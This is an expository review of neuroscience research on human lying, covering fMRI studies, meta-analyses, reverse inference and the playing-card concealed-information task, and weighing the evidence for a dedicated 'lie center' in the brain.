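# The neuroscience of human lying and the absence of a dedicated lie center

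## What a lie center would be and how one would look for it

Neuroscientists have been scanning the brains of people telling lies since 2001. They want to know whether the brain has a region used only for lying, or whether people lie using the same general processes they use for other difficult things. Part of the interest was practical, because a polygraph detects signs of emotional arousal, such as sweating and a faster pulse, which an honest person may also show. A scanner might, at least in principle, detect the process of deception itself, as Farah et al. (2014) explain in a review of the field.

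Cephos, a company that sold lie detection by brain scan, claimed on its website that lying activates "specific, discrete parts of the brain" (quoted in Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009, *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit*). Researchers now tend to describe something more diffuse. Bratu, Zamfirache and colleagues (2026), introducing their own experiment in *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, summarize the imaging work as showing a distributed network of prefrontal regions, regions that monitor conflict between responses, and deeper structures that deal with memory and emotion. Choosing between these two accounts requires first defining a lie, and then deciding what would count as a lie center.

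### Lying, deceiving, and being good at it

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that someone else will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). One odd consequence is that a lie can be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is misleading them, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner still lied. A lie also doesn't have to work. A child who says she got no homework today, knowing that she did, has lied even if nobody believes her.

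Deception is the wider term, for any act meant to create a false belief. A faked limp can deceive, and so can a true statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. So he has. She also had a date with him the night before. (Many philosophers keep the word "deceive" for attempts that succeed. Experimenters are usually less strict, since a participant in a scanner may have nobody to fool.)

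This is a problem for the experiments, because most of them use instructed lies, which are false answers that participants give because the experimenter told them to. According to *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a 2016 brief from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, many researchers worry that conscientiously following such instructions is not lying at all. The definition above supports their concern, because the experimenter already knows that the answer is false. A chosen lie, which the participant decides to tell, usually for gain, is closer to real lying but harder to arrange.

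One might also look in the brain for either the ability to lie or the inclination to lie. The ability is whether a person can produce a workable lie when trying to or told to, and the inclination is how readily the person chooses to lie when free to be honest. Verschuere and in ´t Hout (2016), in *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, measured both in 50 violent offenders in Dutch forensic institutions. The men answered easy questions, such as whether it was 2014, after a cue that told them to lie, told them to be truthful, or let them choose. When told which to do, they made errors on 32% of lies and 18% of truths, and the lies took about a tenth of a second longer.

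When the men could choose whether to lie, they lied on 22% of trials, and 42% of them never lied. Lying was financially risky, since slow and wrong answers cost them money. Men who scored high on a questionnaire about grandiose and manipulative traits chose to lie 31% of the time, compared with 10% for men who scored low, yet the study found no clear link between those traits and how hard lying was. Men who chose to lie more often did lose less time when ordered to lie, but this correlation can't show whether they lied more because it was easier for them or whether practice had made it easier. Still, the results make it quite possible that some part of the brain affects how readily people lie but has little to do with how they carry out a lie.

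### Three tests, and what can be used to run them

A lie center would be a brain region that is active in all kinds of lying, necessary for lying, and not needed for other tasks. A region could fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other two.

Farah and her co-authors point out that people lie for gain and to spare feelings, about grave matters and trivial ones, and that each kind of lie may have its own neural correlates. There is some evidence for this. Ganis (2009) cites an earlier scanning study, which compared well-rehearsed lies with spontaneous ones, as a test of the idea that partly separate systems support different types of lies. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that both kinds in that study raised activity at the front of the prefrontal cortex and around the hippocampus, a structure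 important for memory. A lie center would have to be among the regions that all kinds of lies activate.

A lie center would also have to be inactive in comparable tasks that don't involve lying, and such tasks are hard to choose. A game in which everyone knows that "yes" means "no" is a better comparison than resting in the scanner, because the player has to override the natural answer but nobody ends up with a false belief. A region that is equally active in the game and in lying is not devoted to lying.

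Some brain regions come near this standard for other things. Nancy Kanwisher of MIT, in her chapter of the volume by Bizzi and colleagues, describes the fusiform face area, which is most active when a person looks at faces, and another area that is most active for places. Both also respond to mental images. When volunteers pictured either a famous person or a familiar place, Kanwisher could tell which it was on more than 80% of trials by inspecting the signals from these two areas by eye. She stresses that the conditions were favorable, because the volunteers were cooperative and good at mental imagery. But nothing about the brain in general rules out a similar area for lying.

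The last test is necessity, meaning that lying should fail if the region stops working properly. This is a weak requirement by itself, because a person who cannot understand a question cannot lie in answer to it, yet nobody would call the language areas a lie center. Stronger evidence would be a person who can no longer lie but still remembers, reasons and switches between rules as well as before.

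Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) helps with the first two tests by showing where activity rises during various kinds of lies and during other tasks, but a region could be active during every lie without contributing to it. To test necessity, researchers study patients with brain lesions, or they stimulate the brain through the scalp with magnetic pulses or weak currents and observe whether lying changes. Damage from strokes and tumors does not follow the boundaries between regions, and stimulation spreads to neighboring tissue. Both methods can also leave it unclear whether the person has lost some of the ability to lie or only the inclination.

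The regions found in these studies mostly belong to systems already known from other research. One such system is executive control, the general processes that hold goals in mind, switch between rules and override habits. It depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. Executive control is useful to a liar, who has to keep two versions of events in mind at once.

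Response inhibition is the part of executive control that holds back a ready response. People use it when they stop themselves from pressing a button, or when they name the ink color of a word instead of reading it. When people lie, the ready response is usually the truth.

Mentalizing, also called theory of mind, is working out what another person believes, wants or will infer. It often involves the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Choosing a true remark that will mislead someone takes much more mentalizing than answering "no" on cue, which takes hardly any.

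### The first scan of people lying

fMRI does not record the firing of neurons. When a part of the brain becomes more active, extra blood flows to it, bringing more oxygen than the tissue uses up. Blood that is rich in oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less than blood that has lost it, so the local signal rises. The rise is slow, peaking some four to six seconds after the event, and each point in the image averages over perhaps a few million neurons. A scan could therefore miss a small population of cells that cared only about lying, if they sat mixed in among others. What it can test is the claim about regions.

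Researchers can learn little from a single brain image because the whole brain is always active. They instead use a contrast, the difference in measured activity between two conditions. Marcus Raichle, another contributor to the volume by Bizzi and colleagues, gives the example of reading aloud. Researchers scan people while they read words aloud and while they only look at words, then subtract the second measurement from the first. The remaining activity should belong to speaking rather than seeing. Researchers then usually average over a group, since one person's difference image is noisy. For lying, the contrast is activity during lies minus activity during truthful answers.

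The first fMRI study of lying used this design. *Behavioural and functional anatomical correlates of deception in humans* (Spence, 2001) describes a computerized interrogation that 30 volunteers took outside the scanner and ten young men took inside it. The men answered quick yes-or-no questions about things they might have done that day, such as drinking coffee, both truthfully and with lies. They took about 200 milliseconds longer to lie, and when they lied, there was more activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, in both hemispheres. Verschuere and in ´t Hout also list medial prefrontal, premotor and left inferior parietal regions, and Meier and colleagues add the anterior cingulate cortex, which is on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and helps to monitor conflict between responses.

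Meier and colleagues recount that Spence's group began with two predictions. Holding back the truth should engage the ventral part of the prefrontal cortex, and making up the lie should engage the DLPFC. The results largely supported the first prediction. The DLPFC is not among the regions that these later papers list, which is perhaps unsurprising, because a person lying about a yes-or-no question only has to give the other answer. Verschuere and in ´t Hout, whose task derives from Spence's, draw on a theory that divides lying into four steps: the truth comes to mind, the person decides to lie, constructs the lie, and acts sincere. Instructions remove the need to decide, and using a computer removes the need to act sincere, so Spence's volunteers carried out only a fairly small part of lying in the scanner.

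Even for that slice, the subtraction removes only what the two conditions share. Any difference between them other than the lying is a confound and ends up in the result. The 200 milliseconds are one candidate, since a region that works longer on each answer can produce a larger signal whatever it is working on. The choice of what to lie about can be another. Farah and her co-authors describe an experiment by Jonathan Hakun and colleagues in which each person picked a number and later saw a series of numbers in the scanner. Prefrontal and parietal activity was higher for the chosen number when people denied having picked it, but also when they looked at it and said nothing. Only three people were tested, but it happened in all three.

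A contrast can also mislead readers about whether the signal rose or fell. *To lie or to tell the truth?* examined brain activity before people chose whether to deceive an opponent. The signal in the right angular gyrus, close to the TPJ, was higher before deceptive choices than before honest ones. But the estimates there were negative, so the signal had fallen less before deceptive choices, not risen more.

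Better experiments can deal with most confounds, but they can do little about the fact that lying is usually harder than telling the truth. Farah and her co-authors make this a separate objection, arguing that a liar normally has to remember more and hold more back, so executive control would appear in the contrast between lying and truth-telling even if the experimenter had matched everything else. They add that truthful answers sometimes make equal or greater demands, and that at least one imaging study has found this. Pooled analyses show considerable agreement between laboratories on where activity rises, but they don't establish what those regions are doing.

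### From activity back to lying

Suppose that a region is active during lies. It is tempting to run this backwards and conclude, when the region lights up, that the person is lying. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, a paper from 2006, treats this kind of argument under the name reverse inference: concluding that a mental process took place because a region associated with it was active. As a piece of logic it is invalid, in the same way as "when it rains the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained". It can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

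P(lying | active) = P(active | lying) × P(lying) ÷ [P(active | lying) × P(lying) + P(active | not lying) × P(not lying)]

Here P(lying) is how likely lying was before anyone looked at the scan, and the bar means "given".

In an invented example, a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve lying and 40% of tasks that do not, and one task in ten involves lying. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 involve lying, and the region is active in 80 of them. It is also active in 360 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 440 tasks with activity, or 18%, therefore involve lying. Anyone who took the activity as proof of a lie would be wrong about 82% of the time, even though the region is active in most tasks that involve lying.

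If half of all tasks involved lying, the same activity would indicate lying with a probability of 67%. If lying stayed at one in ten tasks but the region were active in only 1% of the others, the probability would be 90%. A lie center would provide this second improvement. Reverse inference is safe when a region is active if, and only if, the process is going on, which is what the first two tests for a lie center together require.

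Real brain regions are seldom so selective. Poldrack tried this calculation on Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A cube of tissue 20 millimeters wide was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity in the cube raises the probability that it does to only 69%. By the usual convention that is weak evidence, even though Broca's area is one of the best-known specialized areas in the brain. A smaller cube gave stronger evidence, and Poldrack warns that the numbers are rough because the database sorted mental processes into very coarse categories.

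Skeptics of a lie center also make a reverse inference if they see prefrontal activity during lies and conclude that the liar was using response inhibition. Spence's group had better support for this inference than most, because they had predicted the ventral prefrontal activity and also found slower answers during lies. Poldrack recommends this kind of converging behavioral evidence. Even so, Spence's group concluded only that the region might be generating lies or withholding the truth. To support the stronger claim that no deception region exists, researchers need experiments that vary lying while keeping mental effort the same, and evidence of what happens when the region is damaged or disturbed.

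## What pooled brain scans of lying show

Most fMRI studies of lying are small. The contrasts that Meier and colleagues pooled in 2021 came from samples of five to 48 people. Studies of this size miss real effects and sometimes report chance findings, so the list of regions from any one of them is weak evidence by itself. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and looks for regions that appear repeatedly. Researchers have published at least six on lying since 2009, most of them using activation likelihood estimation (ALE).

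### From tables of peaks to a map

Brain imaging papers usually print a table of peaks, the points where the difference between two conditions was greatest. Three coordinates give each peak's position in a standard brain template. ALE needs only these tables, so it can include studies whose original scans are unavailable.

Reported peak positions are only approximate, because brains differ in shape and laboratories align them to the template in different ways. The software therefore first replaces each peak with a Gaussian distribution, a three-dimensional bell curve that is highest at the reported position and fades over roughly a centimeter. It gives larger studies more weight. Combining the blurred peaks from one experiment produces a map that gives every voxel (a small cube of the image, typically 2 millimeters wide) a probability that the experiment's activation was located there.

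Next the software combines the maps from all the experiments, one voxel at a time. If p1, p2 and so on up to pn are the probabilities from n experiments, the ALE value is the probability that at least one of them activated the voxel:

ALE = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If three experiments had peaks near a voxel and gave it probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and the rest gave it zero, its ALE value would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.049. Published values are around this size, and they are low because a voxel is tiny. The highest in the map by Meier and colleagues was 0.067, which does not mean that the region is active in 6.7% of lies.

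Finally, because random peaks would sometimes pile up in one place, the software scatters peaks at random thousands of times and records how high the values get. Only clusters that random scattering rarely matches stay on the final map.

Such a map shows where studies agree but not where lying has a large effect, because a barely significant peak counts as much as an enormous one. ALE also can't show how often experiments find no difference between lying and truth-telling, because those experiments have no peaks to enter. The 2014 meta-analysis by Farah and her co-authors, for example, included only studies with at least one peak.

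### Lies next to other demanding tasks

Christ, Van Essen and colleagues (2009), in *The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception*, made four maps of brain activity by pooling earlier experiments. One map showed contrasts between deceptive and truthful answers. The other three covered parts of executive control: working memory (keeping information in mind while using it), response inhibition, and switching between tasks. They included these three because a map of lying alone cannot distinguish a lie center from a general system that people also use when they lie.

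According to Meier and colleagues, 10 of the 13 peak regions in the deception map matched at least one of three parts of executive control. Working memory overlapped most with the map. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex matched only working memory. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula (a fold of cortex beneath the side of the frontal lobe) matched more than one of the three. The exceptions included the inferior parietal lobule, the lower part of the parietal lobe, which matched none of them in either hemisphere.

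The prominence of working memory is a little surprising, because the first scanning study mainly emphasized holding back the truth, and inhibition is still the most obvious explanation. But a liar also has to keep both versions of events in mind and remember which one to give. The experimental design may account for some of working memory's prominence, since participants who get a new cue to lie or tell the truth every few seconds have to keep that cue in mind as well.

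Christ and colleagues compared maps from different groups of people, but *Right inferior frontal gyrus activation as a neural marker of successful lying*, a 2013 experiment, tested lying and working memory in the same 15 people with one task. Participants memorized a string of four or six digits, then saw a single digit and indicated, truthfully or falsely, whether it matched. They were slower and less accurate with the heavier memory load and when they lied. As Christ and colleagues would predict, the heavier load and lying both raised activity in the middle frontal gyrus and the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. The heavier load also raised it in the DLPFC, among other places, and lying also raised it in the superior frontal gyrus.

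The "marker" in the title is activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus when people lied successfully under a heavy load. The term overstates the finding, because this region is among those that researchers most often connect with response inhibition in tasks where nobody lies.

### More studies, much the same regions

Farah and her co-authors pooled 321 activation peaks from 28 contrasts in 23 studies, using each dataset only once. Lies raised activity more consistently than chance would predict in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula, the inferior parietal lobule and the upper part of the frontal lobe's inner surface. They reported that no region was active in all, or nearly all, of the studies, and attributed this partly to differences in tasks, scanners, sample sizes and statistical thresholds.

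A lie center would have to be active in every kind of lie, so this result counts against one, but how much depends on how well the studies could detect it. If each of the 23 studies had a 90% chance of detecting a real lie center, about 21 of them should have found it, and Farah and her co-authors would have noticed. If the chance was only 50%, 11 or 12 would have found it, and the lie center would look just like the other regions on the map. The result is therefore strong evidence against a region with a strong signal in every lie, but much weaker evidence against one with a weak signal.

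Later meta-analyses included more studies. In *Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory?* (2019), Yu, Tao and colleagues pooled 583 peaks from 61 contrasts, with 991 participants, and found ten clusters. Most were in the regions that Farah and her co-authors had listed. The others included the right caudate, a structure deep in the brain, and areas near the front of both frontal lobes.

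Yu and colleagues also tested whether this pattern was specific to lying or common to any false statement. They made a second map from 28 studies of false memory, in which people say something untrue but believe it. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and later "recognize" a similar word that was never on it. The two maps shared one cluster, in the left superior frontal gyrus. Lies produced more consistent activity than false memories in the right insula and the neighboring temporal cortex, the left inferior parietal lobule and the right superior frontal gyrus. No region was more consistently active for false memories than for lies.

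This is some evidence that the pattern does not come from falsehood alone, but lying may have been the harder task. Yu and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether the result would disappear, or even reverse, if lying were easier and the memory task harder. Direct comparisons of lies and false memories have had mixed results. Yu and colleagues cite two small scanning studies in which lies produced more frontal and parietal activity than false memories did. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* reports that lies and false memories both produced more prefrontal activity than true memories, with no difference between the two. Its participants were told to lie about whether they remembered words from a list, a task with very little at stake.

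The analysis by Meier and colleagues pooled the most peaks: 977 from 127 contrasts in 45 studies. It found seven clusters: the insula on both sides, the left superior frontal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus on both sides (part of the inferior parietal lobule), and one more frontal cluster in each hemisphere. The abstract calls the last two medial, but their coordinates are 40 and 48 millimeters from the midline, in or near the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC).

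Its total of 2,836 subjects must count many people several times, because the sample sizes listed for the 45 studies add up to little more than a thousand. One study of lies about personal and general questions supplies nine overlapping contrasts. Repeated contrasts from the same people can make agreement look stronger than it is, so Yu and colleagues kept only the most relevant one whenever contrasts overlapped.

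Meier and colleagues then examined how the seven regions are connected. They drew a small sphere around each peak and searched a database of about 16,900 imaging experiments on all sorts of tasks for those that reported activity inside it. They then ran ALE on these experiments to see where else activity tended to appear. The seven regions were often active together, and the supramarginal gyrus on each side had links to all six others. They conclude that the supramarginal gyrus is a key component of the social side of deception.

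That seems too strong. The connections come mostly from experiments that had nothing to do with lying, so they show which regions work together in general. By the paper's own classification, 8 of the 45 studies involved neither instructed nor natural deception. In some of these, people judged lies told by others or followed stories about cooperation and deceit. Following such a story takes mentalizing even if the person in the scanner never lies, and this could have strengthened the parietal result.

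The same database is more useful for testing whether these regions are devoted to lying. Of all the types of task in it, the right insula was most strongly linked to tasks involving pain, the left insula to tasks with rewards, and the left superior frontal gyrus to tapping fingers and pressing buttons. Several of the regions were also strongly linked to attention, working memory or language.

Delgado-Herrera and colleagues (2021) sorted 59 contrasts by how closely the task resembled real lying, based on whether it involved an intention to lie, social interaction, and a motive. Of these, intention was missing most often. Instructed lies engaged the left angular gyrus and the right inferior frontal gyrus. Intention was associated with activity in the left lateral occipital cortex, a largely visual area that appears in none of the other maps. Monetary reward made no detectable difference.

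The most realistic tasks activated only the right insula and the anterior cingulate, fewer regions than the artificial ones. Perhaps natural lies take less effort, or draw on a wider network that differs from one lie to the next. The small set of realistic experiments may also have less power to show agreement across experiments.

These analyses agree substantially on the insula and the prefrontal cortex around it, but less on other regions. Even an earlier meta-analysis that added more interactive tasks found nearly the same network as Christ and colleagues. But the analyses are not independent replications, because more than half of the studies that Meier and colleagues pooled were already in the set that Yu and colleagues used. Most of the studies in both sets also used instructed lies, so the agreement partly reflects how the laboratories chose to study lying.

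### Rehearsed lies and practiced liars

Pooling also assumes that the studies are similar enough for an average to be meaningful. Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues questioned this in their 2003 paper, *Neural correlates of different types of deception*. They scanned ten people telling two types of lies: memorized lies that fit into a coherent story, and spontaneous lies that did not. The memorized lies produced more activity at the front of the right frontal lobe, while the spontaneous lies produced more in the anterior cingulate.

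Farah and her colleagues also report that memorized lies produced less activity than unpracticed ones in every deception-related region the study identified, except one linked to retrieving memories. The two kinds of lies differed in both rehearsal and coherence, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

Morgan et al. (2009), following up this study, attribute to it the view that deception has no single neural signature, because there are many ways to lie and each draws on different networks. A difference between two kinds of lie doesn't prove this, because they could differ in some brain regions and still share a lie center in another.

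*Neural processes underlying self- and other-related lies* (2009) comes closer to testing it. It reports brain regions whose activity varied with how well people performed when they lied about themselves or about someone else. Some of these regions differed between the two kinds of lie. Both kinds also involved a network of cingulate, insular and prefrontal areas, but earlier work had already linked that network to performance on interference tasks, in which people must ignore a distracting response, so it is not specific to lying. With only 14 people scanned, the study could easily have missed a smaller shared region.

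The effects of practice are another reason to doubt that the prefrontal activity usually seen during lying is specific to lying. Farah and her co-authors cite a behavioral study in which people were slower to lie than to tell the truth before training but no slower afterward, though their answers were just as false. If the prefrontal activity reflects effort, it should also fade with practice, as it does on many other tasks. A lie center might become somewhat more efficient with practice too, so a modest decline wouldn't rule one out, but it could not become inactive while people were still lying.

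Brain scans taken after practice suggest the same for at least some people. Yu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shao and Lee in which people with strong psychopathic tendencies found lying easier after repeated practice and showed a weaker neural signal for it. Verschuere and in ´t Hout found no robust link between psychopathic traits and how much harder lying was than telling the truth among Dutch offenders, but these offenders had only 24 practice trials, with questions as simple as whether fire is hot, before a single test session. Psychopathic traits might affect how fast people learn to lie rather than how well they do it at first. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different tasks and participants.

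Farah and her co-authors mention another group of offenders, with antisocial personality disorder, many of whom did not show the typical prefrontal pattern when instructed to lie. If they lied successfully without it, the pattern is not necessary for lying. But scans of a single person are noisy, so it is easy to mistake a weak response for an absent one.

### Inhibition and workload in recordings from the scalp

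fMRI is too slow to show the order of events within a lie. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage from electrodes on the scalp, follows activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly. Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel (2026), in *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, used it to study lies about the future. Their 114 participants first rated 168 possible plans, such as having children or learning an instrument. A few days later they saw the plans they most and least wanted to carry out, and indicated by button whether they wanted each one. They answered truthfully in some blocks and lied in others.

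Lies took 1,103 milliseconds on average, compared with 826 for truthful answers. People followed the instruction to lie 91% of the time and the instruction to tell the truth 96% of the time. The voltage over the middle of the frontal lobe was more negative for lies than for truths between 10 and 80 milliseconds after the button press. Researchers connect this signal, the medial frontal negativity, with inhibition and with conflict between responses, and think it originates in the anterior cingulate. The difference was larger for plans people wanted than for plans they didn't want, perhaps because the truth about a wanted plan is harder to hold back.

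The design also had to keep people who were told to lie for a whole block from mentally swapping the two buttons and continuing to tell the truth. To detect this, Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues occasionally displayed a button's meaning and asked participants to answer truthfully. They excluded three participants who had apparently swapped the buttons. Instructed lying on a two-button task is evidently similar enough to following a changed rule that some people do that instead.

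When participants repeated the task, the gap in response time between lies and truths shrank from about 317 to 238 milliseconds, but the difference in medial frontal negativity, a signal of conflict, did not change detectably. This complicates the idea that practice simply makes lies automatic, although one repetition is very little practice.

Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues review earlier studies that provide a better argument against a fixed signature of lying. A broad wave called the late positive component gets larger when something stands out and smaller when a task takes up more attention. In tests where people hide that they recognize a rare item, the wave is larger for the concealed item, but in tasks with equal numbers of lies and truths, it is smaller for lies, which researchers interpret as a sign of workload. So lying can make the wave larger or smaller, depending on what else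 the task requires. Even the medial frontal negativity is not fully reliable, since in one earlier study, whose participants had planned a theft, it was larger when they told the truth.

### What an averaged map can hide

Pooled scans show that most of the large regions on the deception map are also active when people remember digits, stop themselves from responding or switch rules, so these regions are not devoted to lying. The overlap is weaker evidence that lying consists of those processes, because that conclusion would be a reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process. Several of the regions also matched more than one of the three maps that Christ and colleagues used for comparison.

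The overlap also doesn't rule out a smaller area that responds only to lying. The largest cluster that Yu and colleagues found covers 922 voxels, or about 7.4 cubic centimeters, the volume of a cube nearly 2 centimeters wide. A patch a few millimeters wide could sit inside it, surrounded by tissue that responds to any difficult task, and the method would blur the two together. Christ and colleagues even found one peak in the left internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibers. The activity behind it probably came from nearby gray matter.

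Averaging across people makes this worse. Researchers usually locate the fusiform face area separately in each person because its exact position varies, and a group average can blur such a region. A fairer search for a small lie center would scan each person during several kinds of lies and several equally hard tasks without lies, then look for voxels that respond only to the lies. A meta-analysis of group peaks can't do that, however many studies it includes, and it can't detect differences in how regions work together. *Deceptive but Not Honest Manipulative Actions Are Associated with Increased Interaction* reports that two frontal regions, the middle and inferior frontal gyri, interacted more during deceptive actions than during honest ones meant to manipulate an opponent. If this result holds up, part of what distinguishes deception could be how general-purpose regions interact, which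 would not amount to a lie center.

None of this is evidence of a hidden lie center. The inferior parietal lobule comes closest to being a candidate on the pooled maps because it matched none of the three executive maps, but three comparisons are too few to rule out other functions. Yu and colleagues attribute its activity to mentalizing, which fits lies told to another person better than lies told to a computer on cue. Some of the activity may also come from recognition, because in many of the experiments people lied about an item they had memorized or picked out beforehand.

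## The playing-card task and the lie detectors built on it

Pooled scans describe groups, but a lie detector has to work on one person, and ideally on one answer. Much of the early work toward a brain-based detector used a task with playing cards. Daniel Langleben, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues adapted it from a police method called the guilty knowledge test, or concealed information test. An examiner asks about a detail of a crime, for example what the thief took, and lists several possible answers, such as a ring, a purse, a notebook, a wristwatch and a handbag. A person who knows the right answer should react to it more strongly than to the others.

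Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2012) point out in *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects* that David Lykken developed the test because he doubted that lying produces any specific bodily response. He meant it to detect knowledge, but Langleben's group used it to study lies.

### One card, then two

In *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception* (2002), Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues asked each volunteer to pick one of three sealed envelopes. Each envelope held a $20 bill and the five of clubs, but the volunteers didn't know the contents were the same. They memorized the card, hid it in a pocket and went into the scanner. The researchers told them they could keep the money if they concealed the card from a "computer" that would analyze their brain activity.

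A card then appeared on a screen for three seconds with a question above it, and the volunteer pressed a button for yes or no. The next card followed after a 12-second pause, and the full run of 88 cards took 22 minutes. The five of clubs appeared 16 times with the question "Do you have this card?", and each time the volunteer had to lie by pressing "no". The two of hearts appeared just as often with the same question, but there "no" was the truth. For the ten of spades, the question was whether the card was the ten of spades, so volunteers had to read the questions rather than always press "no". Other cards appeared twice each, partly to relieve the boredom. Anyone who lied about a card other than the one in the pocket would lose the money.

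The scans of 18 people were usable. Lies about the five of clubs produced more activity than truths about the two of hearts in the anterior cingulate, the neighboring superior frontal gyrus, and a strip of left motor and parietal cortex. No region was more active for truths. Langleben's group took this as a sign that telling the truth is the brain's baseline response, which a liar has to suppress.

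The volunteers pressed the same button for both answers, which is a strength of the design. But the five of clubs was also the only card they had held, memorized and hoped to earn money from, so it would probably have stood out even if nobody had asked about it.

The next version addressed this by putting two cards in the envelope, the five of clubs and the seven of spades. Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*, scanned male students, 22 of whom entered the main analysis. One investigator told each student to deny having one card and admit having the other, and let him choose which. A second investigator, at the scanner, then asked him to answer everything truthfully, so that he had someone to deceive. The students saw 240 cards for two seconds each, at irregular intervals. The lie card, the truth card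 and the two of hearts appeared 24 times each, and the remaining 168 were other cards.

### Sorting single answers

Langleben's group then tried to tell single lies from single truths with a decoder, a statistical model trained to predict behavior from a pattern of brain activity. Theirs used logistic regression, which gives each brain region a weight and adds up the weighted signals:

log [P(lie) ÷ P(truth)] = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bnxn

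Here x1 is the change in signal in the first region after a single card, b1 is that region's weight, and b0 is a constant. A positive sum means the answer was more likely a lie than a truth. The final model used 14 regions and some combinations of them, and it classified 78% of the answers correctly, compared with about half for guessing. It was right 76.5% of the time on four additional students, so its accuracy was not due only to quirks of the first 22.

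Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues (2005), in *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, applied a more flexible decoder to scans of the same 22 students. They divided the scanned volume into 560 cubes, each 16 millimeters wide, and recorded the average activity in every cube after each lie or truth. They then used a support vector machine to find a boundary between the two sets of patterns. The boundary could curve, so the meaning of activity in one cube could depend on activity in others. They trained the machine on 99% of the answers, tested it on the remaining 1%, and repeated this 30 times with different random selections. It classified 87.9% of the test answers correctly.

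In those tests the machine had already trained on other answers from the same student, which would rarely be possible with a suspect. Davatzikos and colleagues therefore averaged each student's lies into one image and his truths into another, trained the machine on 21 students, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each student. It classified 39 of the 44 images correctly, or 88.6%. This is good performance on a new person, but each image combined 24 answers, so the test didn't measure how well the machine could classify a single answer.

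The cube that differed most between lies and truths classified only 63.1% of answers correctly by itself. A lie center as big as one of these cubes, with a strong signal, should have done much better, though a smaller or weaker one might not have.

### Buttons and memories

Each student saw 240 cards, and only the 24 showings of the truth card called for a "yes". Students pressed "no" for the lies and for the other 192 cards. This response-frequency confound weakens both accuracy figures, because a decoder could score well by telling a rare press of one button from a common press of another, whether or not lying affected the brain. Testing on held-out answers does not remove the confound, because the held-out lies and truths differ in the same way.

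Some details suggest that the buttons affected the results. Davatzikos and colleagues found that the most informative areas included cortex on both sides of the brain that controls movement and registers touch, and part of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The best single region in the logistic regression was the left inferior parietal lobule, where more activity meant that an answer was more likely to be truthful. Students were slower to tell the truth (806 milliseconds on average, against 717 for lies) and made more errors when they did. Half of them reported deliberately concentrating on the truth card.

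When Langleben and colleagues compared the two envelope cards directly, no region was significantly more active for lies, while many were more active for truths. They concluded that the task's design, especially how much each card stood out, had produced some of the activity previously attributed to deception. They also gave up the assumption that truth is always the default response.

Comparing lies with answers about the two of hearts did show the familiar frontal and parietal activity. Both answers used the "no" button, but only one of the cards came from the envelope, so memory varied while the button stayed the same. Neither this comparison nor the other one, which held memory roughly constant but varied the button, isolates the lie. The frontal activity clearly depended on the choice of comparison, though the latter comparison may have overcorrected by making the truth the odd one out.

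In *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test*, Hakun, Seelig and colleagues (2008) tested whether memory and attention are enough to raise frontal and parietal activity without a lie. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, three people's chosen numbers raised that activity even when they only looked at them. In a third condition, the participants, all women, answered whether each number was greater than 10 (none of the numbers was).

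The lying task always came first, so a woman who had just spent 11 minutes denying her number may still have been in that frame of mind when she only watched. The question about 10 is some evidence against this, because it also followed the lying task, yet most of the pattern disappeared in two of the three women.

The left inferior frontal gyrus was more active for the chosen number in all three women under every condition. Hakun and colleagues suggest that it may mark deception, concealed information, or both. Deception is the less plausible explanation, since two of the three conditions involved no lies. The study's main result ran against the interests of No Lie MRI, a company that sold lie detection by brain scan and partly funded the study.

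Three people are too few to settle much. Gamer and colleagues provide better evidence from 23 participants. Each participant chose an envelope, memorized the jack of spades and the 20-euro note inside, and hid them in a pocket. The experimenter then showed them two more items to memorize, the king of spades and a 100-euro note. In the scanner, participants saw these four items among eight others that had no special meaning, and pressed the same button for every item, so they never had to give a false answer or hold back a true one. Reaction times were no different for the memorized items, so a difference in effort is unlikely to explain the results.

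Remembered items still produced more activity in the inferior frontal cortex on both sides, extending into the insula, and in the right supramarginal gyrus and the supplementary motor area. These are much the same regions that appear on the pooled maps of lying. The hidden items also produced a different response from the ones participants had merely studied, which Gamer and colleagues attributed to how deeply people had processed them beforehand. Activity also rose for the 100-euro note and the king of spades, which were not secret, so the experimenter's request not to reveal the contents of the envelope does not fully explain the results.

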